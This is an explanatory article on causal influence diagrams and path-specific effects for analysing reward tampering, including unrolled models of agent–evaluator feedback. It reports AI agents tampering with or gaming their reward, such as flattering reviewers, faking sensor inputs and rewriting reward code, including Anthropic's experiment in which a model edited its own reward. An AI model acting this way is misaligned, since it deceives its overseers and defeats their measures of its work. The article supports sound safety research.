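# Unrolling Agent–Evaluator Feedback over Time in the Causal Analysis of Reward Tampering

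## What do reward tampering, influence diagrams and path-specific effects mean?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent gains reward by inappropriately influencing the process that produces it. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The reward may come from a person who rates the agent's work, a program that counts points, or a reward model, which is a second AI system that predicts people's ratings. The word "evaluator" covers all three.

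An agent's actions often affect the evaluator as well as the work being evaluated. Researchers study such cases with causal diagrams, which show the routes by which an action can raise reward. The diagrams are simplest when the agent acts once. When the agent and evaluator keep affecting each other, analysts "unroll" the diagram by giving every variable a separate copy for each moment, so that all influence runs forward in time.

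### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual causal account of tampering. An agent can interfere with the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its source code or distorting the human feedback that trains it. It can also interfere with the information the function receives. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, and it stops driving.

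Exploiting a badly written reward function is a different failure, usually called gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of it, including an agent that a developer named Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. Whidden wanted the agent to explore, so the program stored past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent left the first room, reached a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and passers-by, and stayed there because the animations kept producing "new" screens. When Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The agent had not interfered with anything, and the original rule had worked as written but was poorly designed.

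Every new screen went into the store, so the agent's behaviour repeatedly changed the evaluator, as Whidden had designed it to. Influencing an evaluator is therefore not always tampering. The influence has to be inappropriate, and someone has to define what that means.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function using a list of conditions that the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone and not dodging corrections. The user expects the reward function to match the intended one as long as these conditions hold. The agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of them fail. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The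 agent can also change the function's settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will change the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collect both. Visiting the user and stepping on the tiles both change the reward function, but only stepping on the tiles counts as tampering, because the distinction depends on the user's intentions rather than the mechanics of the grid.

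Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) treats reward tampering as an especially troubling form of gaming, while Everitt and colleagues define the two separately, though they later concede that fooling a reward function through its inputs is a form of gaming. Under either usage, the distinction that matters for a causal analysis is between exploiting a scoring rule and changing how reward is produced. Anthropic's example of ordinary gaming is a boat-racing agent that circled the checkpoints forever instead of finishing the course, which left the scoring rule unchanged. Its analogy for tampering is an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to a salary, which changes what the system pays out. In Anthropic's experiment, a language model that had practised milder forms of cheating got access to a copy of its training code and altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model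 trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials.

### Drawing the situation

The simplest case needs only four variables. A is the agent's action, S the state of the work or environment, Z the state of the evaluator, and R the reward. The split between S and Z follows *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which divides an agent's surroundings into a robust part S and a "delicate" part Z. The paper calls a state delicate when it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate to bad effect. Its Z is broader than an evaluator and can include, for example, a person's political beliefs.

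A causal influence diagram shows how these variables affect one another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what the agent maximises, and chance nodes, called structure nodes in some papers, represent everything else. Here A is a decision node, R is a utility node, and S and Z are chance nodes. Arrows run from A to both S and Z, and from both S and Z to R. Researchers also use these diagrams well outside the study of tampering. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, applies them to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

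An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot observe. It does observe a step count from a fitness tracker, so the diagram has an information link to the recommendation from step count but none from physical activity. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, possibly at random, based only on what the information links let it observe. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

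The graph shows only which nodes are connected. To calculate anything, an analyst also needs a structural function for each node except the decisions. This function computes the node's value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term for whatever the model leaves out. Decision nodes have no such function until the agent adopts a policy, which supplies it and turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model. Because a function may ignore one of its inputs, an arrow means only that one variable *may* affect another. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out any direct influence.

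### Interventions and baselines

We find out what an action causes by intervening on it. The intervention do(A = 1) replaces the rule that normally sets A with the constant 1 and leaves every other structural function unchanged. This differs from observing that A was 1. If an agent submits its boldest work only when the reviewer is already in a good mood, bold work and high scores will occur together in the records even if boldness does not raise scores. Intervening on the agent's choice removes the influence of the reviewer's mood on that choice.

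An action's effect is always measured against an alternative, which Pearl (2001) calls the reference value in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. For an agent, the reference value is the baseline action, a default such as submitting an unedited draft or recommending the standard list of posts. The total effect of an action on reward is the reward under that action minus the reward under the baseline.

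The same comparison can be made for part of the system while the rest stays at its baseline. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender whose posts affect both a user's opinions and the user's clicks. They consider how often the user would click on a default post if the user had the opinions that a different post would have produced. No actual user needs to be in that position, because the structural functions determine the answer. We use the opinion function to compute the user's opinions from the different post, then use the click function to compute the clicks from those opinions and the default post.

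Holding a variable "at its baseline" means setting it to the value it would have had without the treatment. Pearl illustrates this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients who get headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. One can ask what the drug does when every patient takes a prescribed dose of aspirin, or what it does when each patient takes the amount they would have taken without the drug. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug then has an effect at any prescribed dose above zero, but none at the patient's baseline dose, which is zero. Path-based analyses of tampering use the second kind of comparison, setting the evaluator to the state it would have had under the baseline action rather than to one the analyst chooses.

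### The effect along a path

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along a chosen set of arrows. Pearl's procedure works on arrows instead of nodes. In each structural function, the inputs that arrive along chosen arrows respond to the new action, while the other inputs keep the values they would have had under the baseline. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this altered model.

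Intervening on arrows rather than nodes matters when paths share nodes. In Pearl's example, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and the outcome Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the effect along the path X → Z → W → Y, we cannot hold Z fixed, because that would block the path, or let it vary freely, because it would then also affect Y directly. The solution is to use Z's new value in the function for W and its baseline value in the function for Y.

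In an invented example of the simpler case, an agent can submit a plain report (a = 0, the baseline) or a polished one that also flatters the reviewer (a = 1). The quality of the work is S = 1 + a, the reviewer's generosity is Z = 1 + 2a, and the score is R = S × Z. There is no randomness. The functions for S and Z can each take a = 0 or a = 1, which gives four combinations.

| Action fed to S | Action fed to Z | S | Z | R | Change from baseline |
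|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The total effect is 5. With the reviewer at baseline, the better work adds 1. With the work at baseline, the more generous reviewer adds 2. The remaining 2 comes from neither path alone, but from the score being a product, so that the extra unit of quality raises the score more with the generous reviewer than with the original one. Statisticians call this remainder a mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calculates it by subtracting the two mixed outcomes from the full outcome and adding back the baseline, which here gives 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If the score were the sum S + Z, it would rise from 2 to 5, and the two separate effects, 1 and 2, would account for the whole increase.

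How much of the 5-point increase came through the evaluator depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the new action back to the baseline. In the example, going back to plain work while the reviewer stays generous lowers the score from 6 to 3, and 2 − (−3) = 5. The identity is exact, but it doesn't determine how much of the interaction between the work and the reviewer to attribute to the evaluator. Changing the reviewer while the work is still plain attributes 2 points to the evaluator, whereas changing the reviewer after the work has improved raises the score from 2 to 6 and attributes 4. Both calculations are correct, but only the second supports the claim that "most" of the reward came through the evaluator.

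In extreme cases, the whole effect comes from the interaction between the direct and indirect paths. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an illustration by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the patient recovers. An agent could do something similar by rewriting a marking scheme to reward one odd kind of essay and then handing in an essay of that kind. It would get no reward for the new essay under the old scheme, or for its old essay under the new one. The effect through the evaluator alone is zero, even though the agent has clearly tampered. Comparing the full reward with the reward when the evaluator is held at its baseline reveals the tampering.

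### Why judge by paths at all

Good work and a changed evaluator can produce the same reward. In the example, the flattering report scores 6, as would a report of quality 6 submitted to the original reviewer. A training process that uses only the score will reinforce both equally, even though the scores arise through different causal paths. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the user cares about what lies in the goal area and rarely about the settings of the reward function, so the user wants the agent to earn its reward by changing what is in the goal area, not by changing those settings.

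Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why the obvious alternative, a reward that penalises bad states of the evaluator, can fail. There may be no acceptable ranking of the states, as with a user's political views, or there may be one that the designers cannot be trusted to write down. Where Z is the physical machinery of the reward function, the penalty may also be unenforceable because, once altered, the machinery may no longer apply it. Judging by paths only requires the designers to say which routes to reward are off limits, not which reviewer or electorate would be ideal.

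Courts reason in a similar way about discrimination in hiring, which is one of Pearl's examples. An applicant's sex may be related to qualifications, and qualifications to being hired, but the employer has to answer only for any influence of sex on the decision that does not pass through qualifications. As in hiring, someone must still decide which paths are legitimate, and it will not always be right to exclude every path through the evaluator. For example, few people would object if an agent gained reward through Z by pointing out a real mistake in a reviewer's marking scheme.

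The two paths in the example were easy to separate because S and Z did not affect each other. The action changed each of them once, and the reward followed. When a real reviewer becomes more generous, that will change what the agent submits next, and the new submission will change the reviewer again. This raises the question of what it means for part of the reward to have "come through the evaluator" when S and Z keep changing each other.

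## Why does a feedback loop defeat a diagram without time?

When an agent and its reviewer keep changing each other, the four-variable diagram needs an arrow from the work S to the evaluator Z and another from Z back to S. These arrows form a cycle, so the drawing is no longer a causal influence diagram, which is acyclic by definition.

The rule against cycles lets an analyst compute a graph's variables one after another, each from parents whose values are already known. In a loop between S and Z, each must be known before the other can be computed.

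### How the cycle arises

The report in week 1 changes the reviewer's standard in week 2, which changes the report in week 3, so no event causes itself. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025; a DAG is a directed acyclic graph) shows that the cycle in a diagram without time comes from how analysts define its variables. If causes precede their effects, two quantities that each belong to a single moment cannot cause each other, because only one can come first. A cycle between two variables therefore requires at least one of them to refer to several points in time.

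Reisach and colleagues call such variables composite. To build one, we choose a set T of time points, take the quantity X at each, and combine these components with a function f, such as an average. The function must give a different result whenever any single component changes. A composite variable can also refer to one moment picked at random, as when a file records the reviewer's strictness on whichever day an auditor visited. One composite variable causes another if some component of the first causes some component of the second.

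"The agent's work this month" and "the evaluator's standard this month" each combine events from different weeks. Suppose the agent submits reports in weeks 1 and 3, the evaluator revises the standard in weeks 2 and 4, and an analyst averages each pair. The first report affects the standard in week 2, which affects the second report, so the month's work and the month's standard each cause the other. Averaging has turned a chain of weekly events into a cycle.

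An analyst can justify leaving a cycle out of a diagram on either of two grounds, which Reisach and colleagues call time-acyclicity and effect-acyclicity. Under time-acyclicity, the latest time point of one variable always comes before the earliest time point of the other, as with the report in week 1 and the standard in week 4. Under effect-acyclicity, the time order would allow a cycle, but the effects that would complete it are absent. In their medical example, patients receive a treatment at times 0 and 6, and doctors measure a symptom at times 4 and 10. A diagram of the two averages can have a single arrow from treatment to symptom only if the symptom at time 4 does not influence the treatment at time 6, which would be true if the doctor had fixed the whole course of treatment in advance.

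Neither time-acyclicity nor effect-acyclicity holds between the month's work and the month's standard. Time-acyclicity fails because the weeks of work and evaluation interleave. Effect-acyclicity would require either that the agent write all its reports without seeing any scores or that the evaluator stay the same whatever the agent submits. Some training processes do use a frozen reward model, but if the agent cannot change the evaluator's state, there is little for an analysis of Z to find.

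A missing arrow can be ambiguous for the same reason. Reisach and colleagues consider a diagram with one arrow, from aspirin to headache. The missing reverse arrow may mean only that the headache in question came after the pill, or it may mean that headaches never lead people to take aspirin, which is false. Similarly, a diagram of a single submission can omit the arrow from Z to S because the agent finishes the work before the reviewer reacts, but the same diagram would be wrong for a working relationship that lasts for months.

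### Models of where the loop settles

One way to keep the cyclic graph is to give up the order of events and use the equations to describe the equilibrium the process reaches. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive such equilibrium models from differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes. Every rate is zero at equilibrium, so setting the rates to zero gives equations that do not involve time. Interventions work as they do in an acyclic model.

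Mooij and colleagues' example of a loop that settles is a row of masses joined by springs. Each mass's resting position depends on its neighbours' positions, and theirs depend on it. Friction brings the row to rest. If someone holds one mass in a new place, the others settle in new positions, which the cyclic equations predict correctly. They use this example to answer the view that causal order is just time order. A causal graph can also describe how fixing some variables changes the resting state of others, and a cycle makes sense in such a graph.

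The approach depends on the system being stable, which they define as converging to the same equilibrium from every starting state. Stability guarantees that the timeless equations have exactly one solution, which is the equilibrium. Their counterexample is a standard model of rabbits and wolves, whose numbers oscillate around an equilibrium without converging to it. An agent that kept finding loopholes and an evaluator that kept closing them might behave the same way. An equilibrium model would then describe a state they never settle into.

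Other systems settle, but can have more than one equilibrium. Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, extend the method to systems with random disturbances, and call the usual assumption of a single static equilibrium "rather strong" because many systems have several. For example, a reviewer might become permanently lenient or permanently strict depending on the first few reports. Both outcomes would then solve the equations, and we would need the history to know which one occurred.

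### A loop in numbers

An invented example shows what an equilibrium model can calculate. The agent's action is a, with a baseline of 0. The quality of the work is S = a + 0.5Z, the reviewer's generosity is Z = 0.4S, and the reward is R = S + Z. A more generous reviewer gives more help, which improves the work, and better work makes the reviewer more generous. The action affects Z only through S.

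Substituting the second equation into the first gives S = a + 0.2S, so S = 1.25a. Then Z = 0.5a and R = 1.75a, so raising a from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1.75 on R.

Because the equations are linear, we can also calculate each route's contribution by multiplying the coefficients along it. The path a → S → R contributes 1, and the path a → S → Z → R contributes 0.4. These are the only routes from a to R that visit no node twice, and together they contribute 1.4. The remaining 0.35 comes from routes that go round the loop from S to Z and back before they reach R. Each circuit multiplies the contribution by the loop gain, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

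| Circuits of the loop | Ending in S → R | Ending in Z → R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Two | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| Three or more | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| All routes | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The table supports several answers to how much reward came through the evaluator. The simple path through Z carries 0.4. All the routes that end with the reviewer's generosity raising the score together carry 0.5. If we also count the routes on which the reviewer's help improved the work, the total is 0.75, which is everything except the direct path. An analyst who reports one of these numbers has to explain which routes it includes.

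### When the loop has no solution

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) proves that an acyclic model always has exactly one solution. A cyclic model may have one, several or none. The paper also shows that a linear model has a unique solution if and only if I − B is invertible, where I is the identity matrix and B is the matrix of coefficients by which the variables affect one another. For the loop between S and Z, this means that the loop gain must not equal 1.

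Suppose the reviewer becomes five times as responsive, so that Z = 2S. The loop gain is now 0.5 × 2 = 1, and substitution gives S = a + S. No value of S satisfies this equation under the new action (a = 1), and every value satisfies it under the baseline (a = 0), so there is no total effect to divide.

A larger gain causes a different problem. If Z = 4S, the gain is 2 and the equations have the unique solution S = −a, which would mean that the action makes the work worse. A real process that updated S and Z in turn would never reach this solution, because each round would double the previous increase. To trust an equilibrium model, the analyst therefore needs evidence that the process settles, as well as a unique solution.

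Even a model that has a solution can lose it when the analyst intervenes. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables, in which two reinforce each other with a gain of 1 and the third counteracts them. We can think of the first two as the work and the reviewer's generosity, and the third as the strictness of an auditor, which increases as both rise. The model has a solution as long as the auditor responds. If the analyst fixes the auditor's strictness at a constant, it no longer offsets the reinforcement, and the model has no solution.

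This matters for the analysis of tampering because its comparisons hold some variables fixed while others change, and the altered models need solutions too. Researchers call a model "simple" if every subset of its variables has a unique solution given the rest. Bongers and colleagues prove that a simple model stays simple after any intervention that fixes variables. According to *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), simple models also keep many of the convenient properties of acyclic ones, including a single probability distribution and graphs with an intuitive causal meaning.

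### What the timeless model can and cannot tell us

We can still make one useful comparison despite the loop, by holding Z fixed. Cutting every arrow into Z and setting Z to its baseline of 0 breaks the loop and gives S = a and R = a, so the action has an effect of 1. This effect would be the same for any other constant value of Z, and even for the model with a gain of 1, where the total effect does not exist. The only requirement is that the cut model has a unique solution, which could fail if S belonged to another loop that bypassed the evaluator.

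An analyst who wants to rule out all influence through the evaluator may need nothing more. The action earns 1 when the evaluator is held fixed and 1.75 when it can respond, so 0.75 depends on the evaluator's response.

A diagram without time causes trouble when some influence through the evaluator is legitimate. On the route a → S → Z → S → R, for example, the reviewer responds to a draft, the response improves the work, and the better work earns more reward. Most people would call this ordinary feedback. The route contributes 0.2 in the table, but Pearl's procedure for path-specific effects cannot isolate it. The procedure feeds each function either the new or the baseline value of an input, while this route needs one value of S for the draft the reviewer saw and another for the revision. The timeless model has only one S. If we let S affect Z and Z affect S, we include every circuit of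 the loop at once. With the arrow from Z to R held at baseline, the effect is then 1.25, which combines the direct path with all the rounds of feedback.

The table's rows come from expanding a linear formula, and they match real rounds of feedback only if the agent and reviewer actually take turns. Multiplying coefficients along each route does not work when the functions are not linear, as when the score is the product of quality and generosity.

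The timeless model also omits the order and speed of events. Mooij and colleagues point out that different dynamics can lead to the same equilibrium model, which does not record the rate of convergence. In the example, suppose the reviewer's generosity drifts towards 0.4S at some speed, while S adjusts quickly. A slow reviewer would leave the reward near 1 for a long time, and a fast one would soon bring it close to 1.75, but the equilibrium model would be the same. Observations of the settled state may not even reveal that there was a loop. Bongers and colleagues construct a linear model in which two variables affect each other, along with one-way models that produce the same distribution of data. The models differ only in what they predict under an intervention.

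Early and late influence on the evaluator become indistinguishable for a related reason. In the framework of Mooij and colleagues, an intervention begins at the start and lasts forever, but an agent might flatter the reviewer for one week and then stop. A stable system returns to the same equilibrium from any state, so the flattery does not change the equilibrium. The agent still keeps the extra reward it collected before the reviewer recovered. An analysis of the settled state would therefore miss temporary tampering, however much reward it produced.

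### Counterfactuals in cyclic models

Counterfactuals can be well defined in a model with a cycle, and *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) gives conditions under which they are. A shift-scale intervention multiplies the output of a variable's structural function by one number and adds another. The variable still responds to its causes unless the multiplier is zero, which fixes it at a constant.

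Their main condition is that the equations form a contraction, which means that applying them once to any two states of the system must shrink the distance between those states by at least a fixed proportion. Applying the equations repeatedly then brings every starting state to the same solution. Saha and colleagues prove that such a model is simple, and that it remains simple under any shift-scale intervention whose multipliers lie between −1 and 1.

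They compare what happened with what would have happened using a twin model, which contains two copies of every variable, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual. Both copies share the same random terms. Their worked example has the same loop coefficients as the example above. Household consumption depends on income with a coefficient of 0.5, and income depends on consumption with a coefficient of 0.4. A policy multiplies the equation for income by 0.8 and then adds 1. For a household with consumption of 1.5 and income of 1, we can solve the actual equations for the random terms. Putting those terms into the altered equations gives a consumption of about 1.98 and an income of about 1.95 under the policy.

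For an agent and its evaluator, this method recovers the total effect of an action, including its effect in a particular case. It also lets us study smaller changes to the evaluator than holding it fixed. If the reviewer in the earlier example were 20 per cent less responsive, so that Z = 0.32S, the total effect of the action would fall from 1.75 to about 1.57.

The guarantee has limits that matter for tampering. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic feedback systems may violate the contraction condition in some part of their range, and that the condition is hard to verify for a simulator with hidden workings. Multipliers above 1 need a further check because they can destroy the contraction. An agent that makes its reviewer more responsive applies such a multiplier, and in the example a multiplier of 5 produces the loop with no total effect.

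Even where the conditions hold, the twin model cannot separate one round of feedback from the next, or early influence from late. Its second copy of S represents the work in a different possible world, not the same work at a later time. The diagram needs a separate S for each moment to distinguish the draft that the reviewer saw from the revision that followed.

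## How is the repeated interaction unrolled over time?

Giving every variable one copy per time step turns the loop between the work and the evaluator into a chain. Researchers in other fields use the same construction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes it for feedback loops in observational studies, and *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* describes it for molecules that regulate each other inside a cell.

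### Building the diagram

Suppose an agent sends a reviewer a report every week and receives a score. We first choose which processes to track, here the agent's action, the quality of the work, the reviewer's generosity and the score. *Action Networks* (2013), which unfolds a causal network into a temporal one, distinguishes variables that persist over time from events that do not. The reviewer's generosity persists, so each week's copy of it needs an arrow to the next week's. Each score is a new event that does not start from the previous week's score.

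The variables chosen to link one period to the next must carry forward everything that matters later. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, call these variables a bridge. In their example, a consumer spends some money in period 1 and saves the rest for period 2. If past spending doesn't affect how much the consumer enjoys later spending, savings are the only bridge. If the consumer gets used to high spending, the same amount brings less satisfaction in period 2, so the bridge must also include past spending. A reviewer can also get used to good reports and start scoring them lower. The diagram then needs a node for the standard the reviewer has come to expect. Without that node, it omits a path by which earlier reports affect the score.

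Next we choose the horizon, the number of steps to draw, and the time step between copies. Real training episodes are usually much longer than three steps, but Everitt and colleagues draw only three because that is enough to show how influence carries over from one step to the next while keeping the diagram readable. A step can be a fixed interval, such as a week, or one round of submission and review.

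We also need an order of events within each step. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (2012), which models games played over time, puts the players' decisions first, then the number of players who chose each action, and then the chance variables. For the weekly report, we can assume that the agent acts, the action determines the quality of the work, the reviewer reacts to it, and the score follows.

*Tradeoffs in Constructing and Evaluating Temporal Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes a temporal diagram as a sequence of ordinary diagrams, one per time slice, with arrows between slices running only from earlier to later ones. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls arrows between slices diachronic and arrows within a slice synchronic. A synchronic arrow causes no problem as long as it follows the order of events within the slice.

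*Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (2013) uses one small network for the starting state and another for the transition from one time slice to the next, and repeats the second as often as necessary, so we don't have to design each slice separately. This assumes that the same rules apply at every step. An evaluator can still change, because its state is one of the variables. For example, the reviewer may become more generous each week while the rule that relates generosity to the quality of the work stays the same.

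We then add the information links. Our agent sees its last report and score, but not the reviewer's generosity. If an agent does not know how its environment or reward function works, Everitt and colleagues also add links from earlier states, actions and rewards, because these give the agent evidence about what it does not know.

Finally, we mark each score as a utility node and specify which copy of the evaluator produces it. This choice can reverse the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values this at −100 in his natural state and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system exposes him three times in a row and we score each step by his state at that step, the rewards are −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100. If we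 score all three steps by his initial state, the total is −300.

### The arrows of a three-step diagram

For three weeks of reports, the procedure gives the following arrows. The number after each letter is the week.

| Arrows | What they represent |
|---|---|
| A_1 → S_1, A_2 → S_2, A_3 → S_3 | The agent's action affects the work |
| A_1 → Z_1, A_2 → Z_2, A_3 → Z_3 | The action affects the reviewer directly, as flattery does |
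| S_1 → Z_1, S_2 → Z_2, S_3 → Z_3 | The reviewer reacts to the work |
| S_1 → R_1, S_2 → R_2, S_3 → R_3 | The quality of the work affects the score |
| Z_1 → R_1, Z_2 → R_2, Z_3 → R_3 | The reviewer's generosity affects the score |
| S_1 → S_2, S_2 → S_3 | The agent builds on its previous report |
| Z_1 → Z_2, Z_2 → Z_3 | The reviewer's generosity persists |
| Z_1 → S_2, Z_2 → S_3 | The reviewer's help affects the next report |
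| S_1 → A_2, S_2 → A_3 (information links) | The agent sees its previous report |
| R_1 → A_2, R_2 → A_3 (information links) | The agent sees its previous score |

If the agent had a longer memory, the diagram would need additional links from week 1 into A_3. Unrolling turns the cycle between S and Z into the chain S_1 → Z_1 → S_2 → Z_2 → S_3 → Z_3, in which no node repeats.

### The loop in numbers

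We can unroll the invented loop whose equilibrium reward was 1.75 per unit of action. It uses only some of the arrows in the table, because the action affects the reviewer only through the work, and neither the work nor the reviewer's generosity carries over directly. The agent takes the same action a at every step, and the reviewer's generosity starts at Z_0 = 0. The equations are S_t = a + 0.5Z_(t−1), Z_t = 0.4S_t and R_t = S_t + Z_t. With a = 1, they give these values.

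| Step | S_t | Z_t | R_t | Part of R_t that avoids the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.68 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.496 | 1.736 | 1 |

Each increase in the reward is a fifth of the one before, so R_t = 1.75(1 − 0.2^t), which approaches 1.75. The part that does not pass through the evaluator is always 1, because its only path is a → S_t → R_t.

Six paths lead from a to R_3. The paths a → S_3 → R_3 and a → S_3 → Z_3 → R_3 contribute 1 and 0.4. Two more begin with S_2, the previous week's work: a → S_2 → Z_2 → S_3 → R_3 contributes 0.2, and the same path with Z_3 between S_3 and R_3 contributes 0.08. The last two begin with S_1 and correspond to going around the loop in the original graph twice. They contribute 0.04 and 0.016. The contributions sum to 1.736.

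The path that contributes 0.2 is the ordinary feedback on a draft, which we could not isolate with Pearl's procedure in the timeless model. Since the draft is now S_2 and the revision S_3, we can let S_2 respond to a while holding the direct input from a to S_3 at its baseline of 0. The reviewer's response is then Z_2 = 0.4 and the revision is S_3 = 0.2. If we also hold the arrow from Z_3 to the reward at baseline, R_3 is 0.2.

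Unrolling also separates the effects of early actions from those of later ones. If the agent can choose a different action each week, the third reward is R_3 = 1.4a_3 + 0.28a_2 + 0.056a_1. An agent that acts only in week 1 receives a reward of 1.4 that week, 0.28 the next and 0.056 the week after. This temporary gain, which an equilibrium model would miss, adds up to 1.75 over time. Of that total, 0.75 comes through the evaluator, and the remaining 1 comes directly from the action in week 1.

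The order of events within a step affects the early values. Suppose the reviewer's generosity depends on the previous week's report, so that Z_t = 0.4S_(t−1), and there was no report before week 1. The first four rewards are then 1, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.68. They still approach 1.75, but the evaluator contributes nothing in week 1 instead of the earlier 0.4.

### A reward function that can change

Everitt and colleagues provide a template for modeling reward tampering, which they call a Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add the settings of the reward function at each step, written Θ_t, which correspond to Z_t. They also add a node with no time index for the reward function the designers intended.

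Actions in this template take effect at the next step, so S_2 depends on S_1 and A_1. Z_2 depends on Z_1, S_1 and A_1, and also on the intended reward function, because users correct the agent according to what they want. The same arrows lead from step 2 to step 3. Each reward R_t depends on S_t and Z_t. The diagram has no A_3, because an action at the last step would affect nothing.

The first action can therefore raise the third reward in two ways. Along A_1 → S_2 → S_3 → R_3, the agent changes the world, and the reward function evaluates the result. Along A_1 → Z_2 → Z_3 → R_3, the agent changes the reward function, and the change persists to the third step.

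In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the settings are two numbers, one for rocks and one for diamonds, each either −1 or 1. The reward at each step is the diamond setting times the number of diamonds in the goal area, plus the rock setting times the number of rocks there. The rock setting starts at 1 and the diamond setting at −1. The user's correction changes the rock setting to −1 and the diamond setting to 1, and each tile flips one of them.

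A rock in the goal area earns 1 at every step before the correction and −1 at every step after it. A diagram with a single Z for the whole episode could not represent this, because the reward for the same work changes during the episode.

The copies of Z also show what the agent gains by changing the settings. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 0 under both the initial and the corrected settings. If the agent flips only the diamond setting, the diamond and rock settings are both 1 and the reward is 2 per step. The intended reward is still 0 because the rock cancels the diamond.

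A second version of the grid models interference with the reward function's input. This input covers only four tiles near the agent, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the part of the goal area that the input shows. The agent can step on special tiles to add fake diamonds to the input. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped over part of a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.

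Everitt and colleagues add an observation node between the state and the reward, and a second node at each step for how the state produces the observation. The agent's action affects this second node, which affects the observation and, through it, the reward. In an unrolled diagram, Z may therefore need several parts, such as one for the scoring rule and another for the camera.

### A process with delicate state

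The second template, from Farquhar and colleagues, has a copy of their robust state S and delicate state Z at every step. They call it a delicate T-step Markov decision process and number the steps from 0 to T. S_t, Z_t and A_t each have an arrow to both S_(t+1) and Z_(t+1). The agent observes S_t, Z_t and R_t before choosing A_t. The reward may depend on the action and on both parts of the state before and after it.

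This template is more general because Z need not be a reward function and because it includes an arrow from Z_t to S_(t+1). One experiment, which uses a simulated recommendation system adapted from work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, shows why that arrow matters. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. The delicate state is a table of how much each type of user likes each type of article. The robust state includes each user type's loyalty, which determines how often users of that type appear.

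At each step, the simulation samples users according to loyalty, and the system chooses an article for each. A user clicks with a probability given by the preference table, and each click earns the system a reward of 1. A click also makes that type of user more loyal, and users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. Users therefore act as the evaluator, since their preferences affect the reward, but they also change the environment, since their clicks affect loyalty and therefore who appears at the next step.

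### The privacy assumption

Everitt and colleagues rule out this kind of influence in their template by assuming that the reward function is private to the agent, which means that no arrow runs from Z_t to any copy of S. The reward function can then influence the world only by changing what the agent does. The assumption is plausible for a program that sends its output only to the agent.

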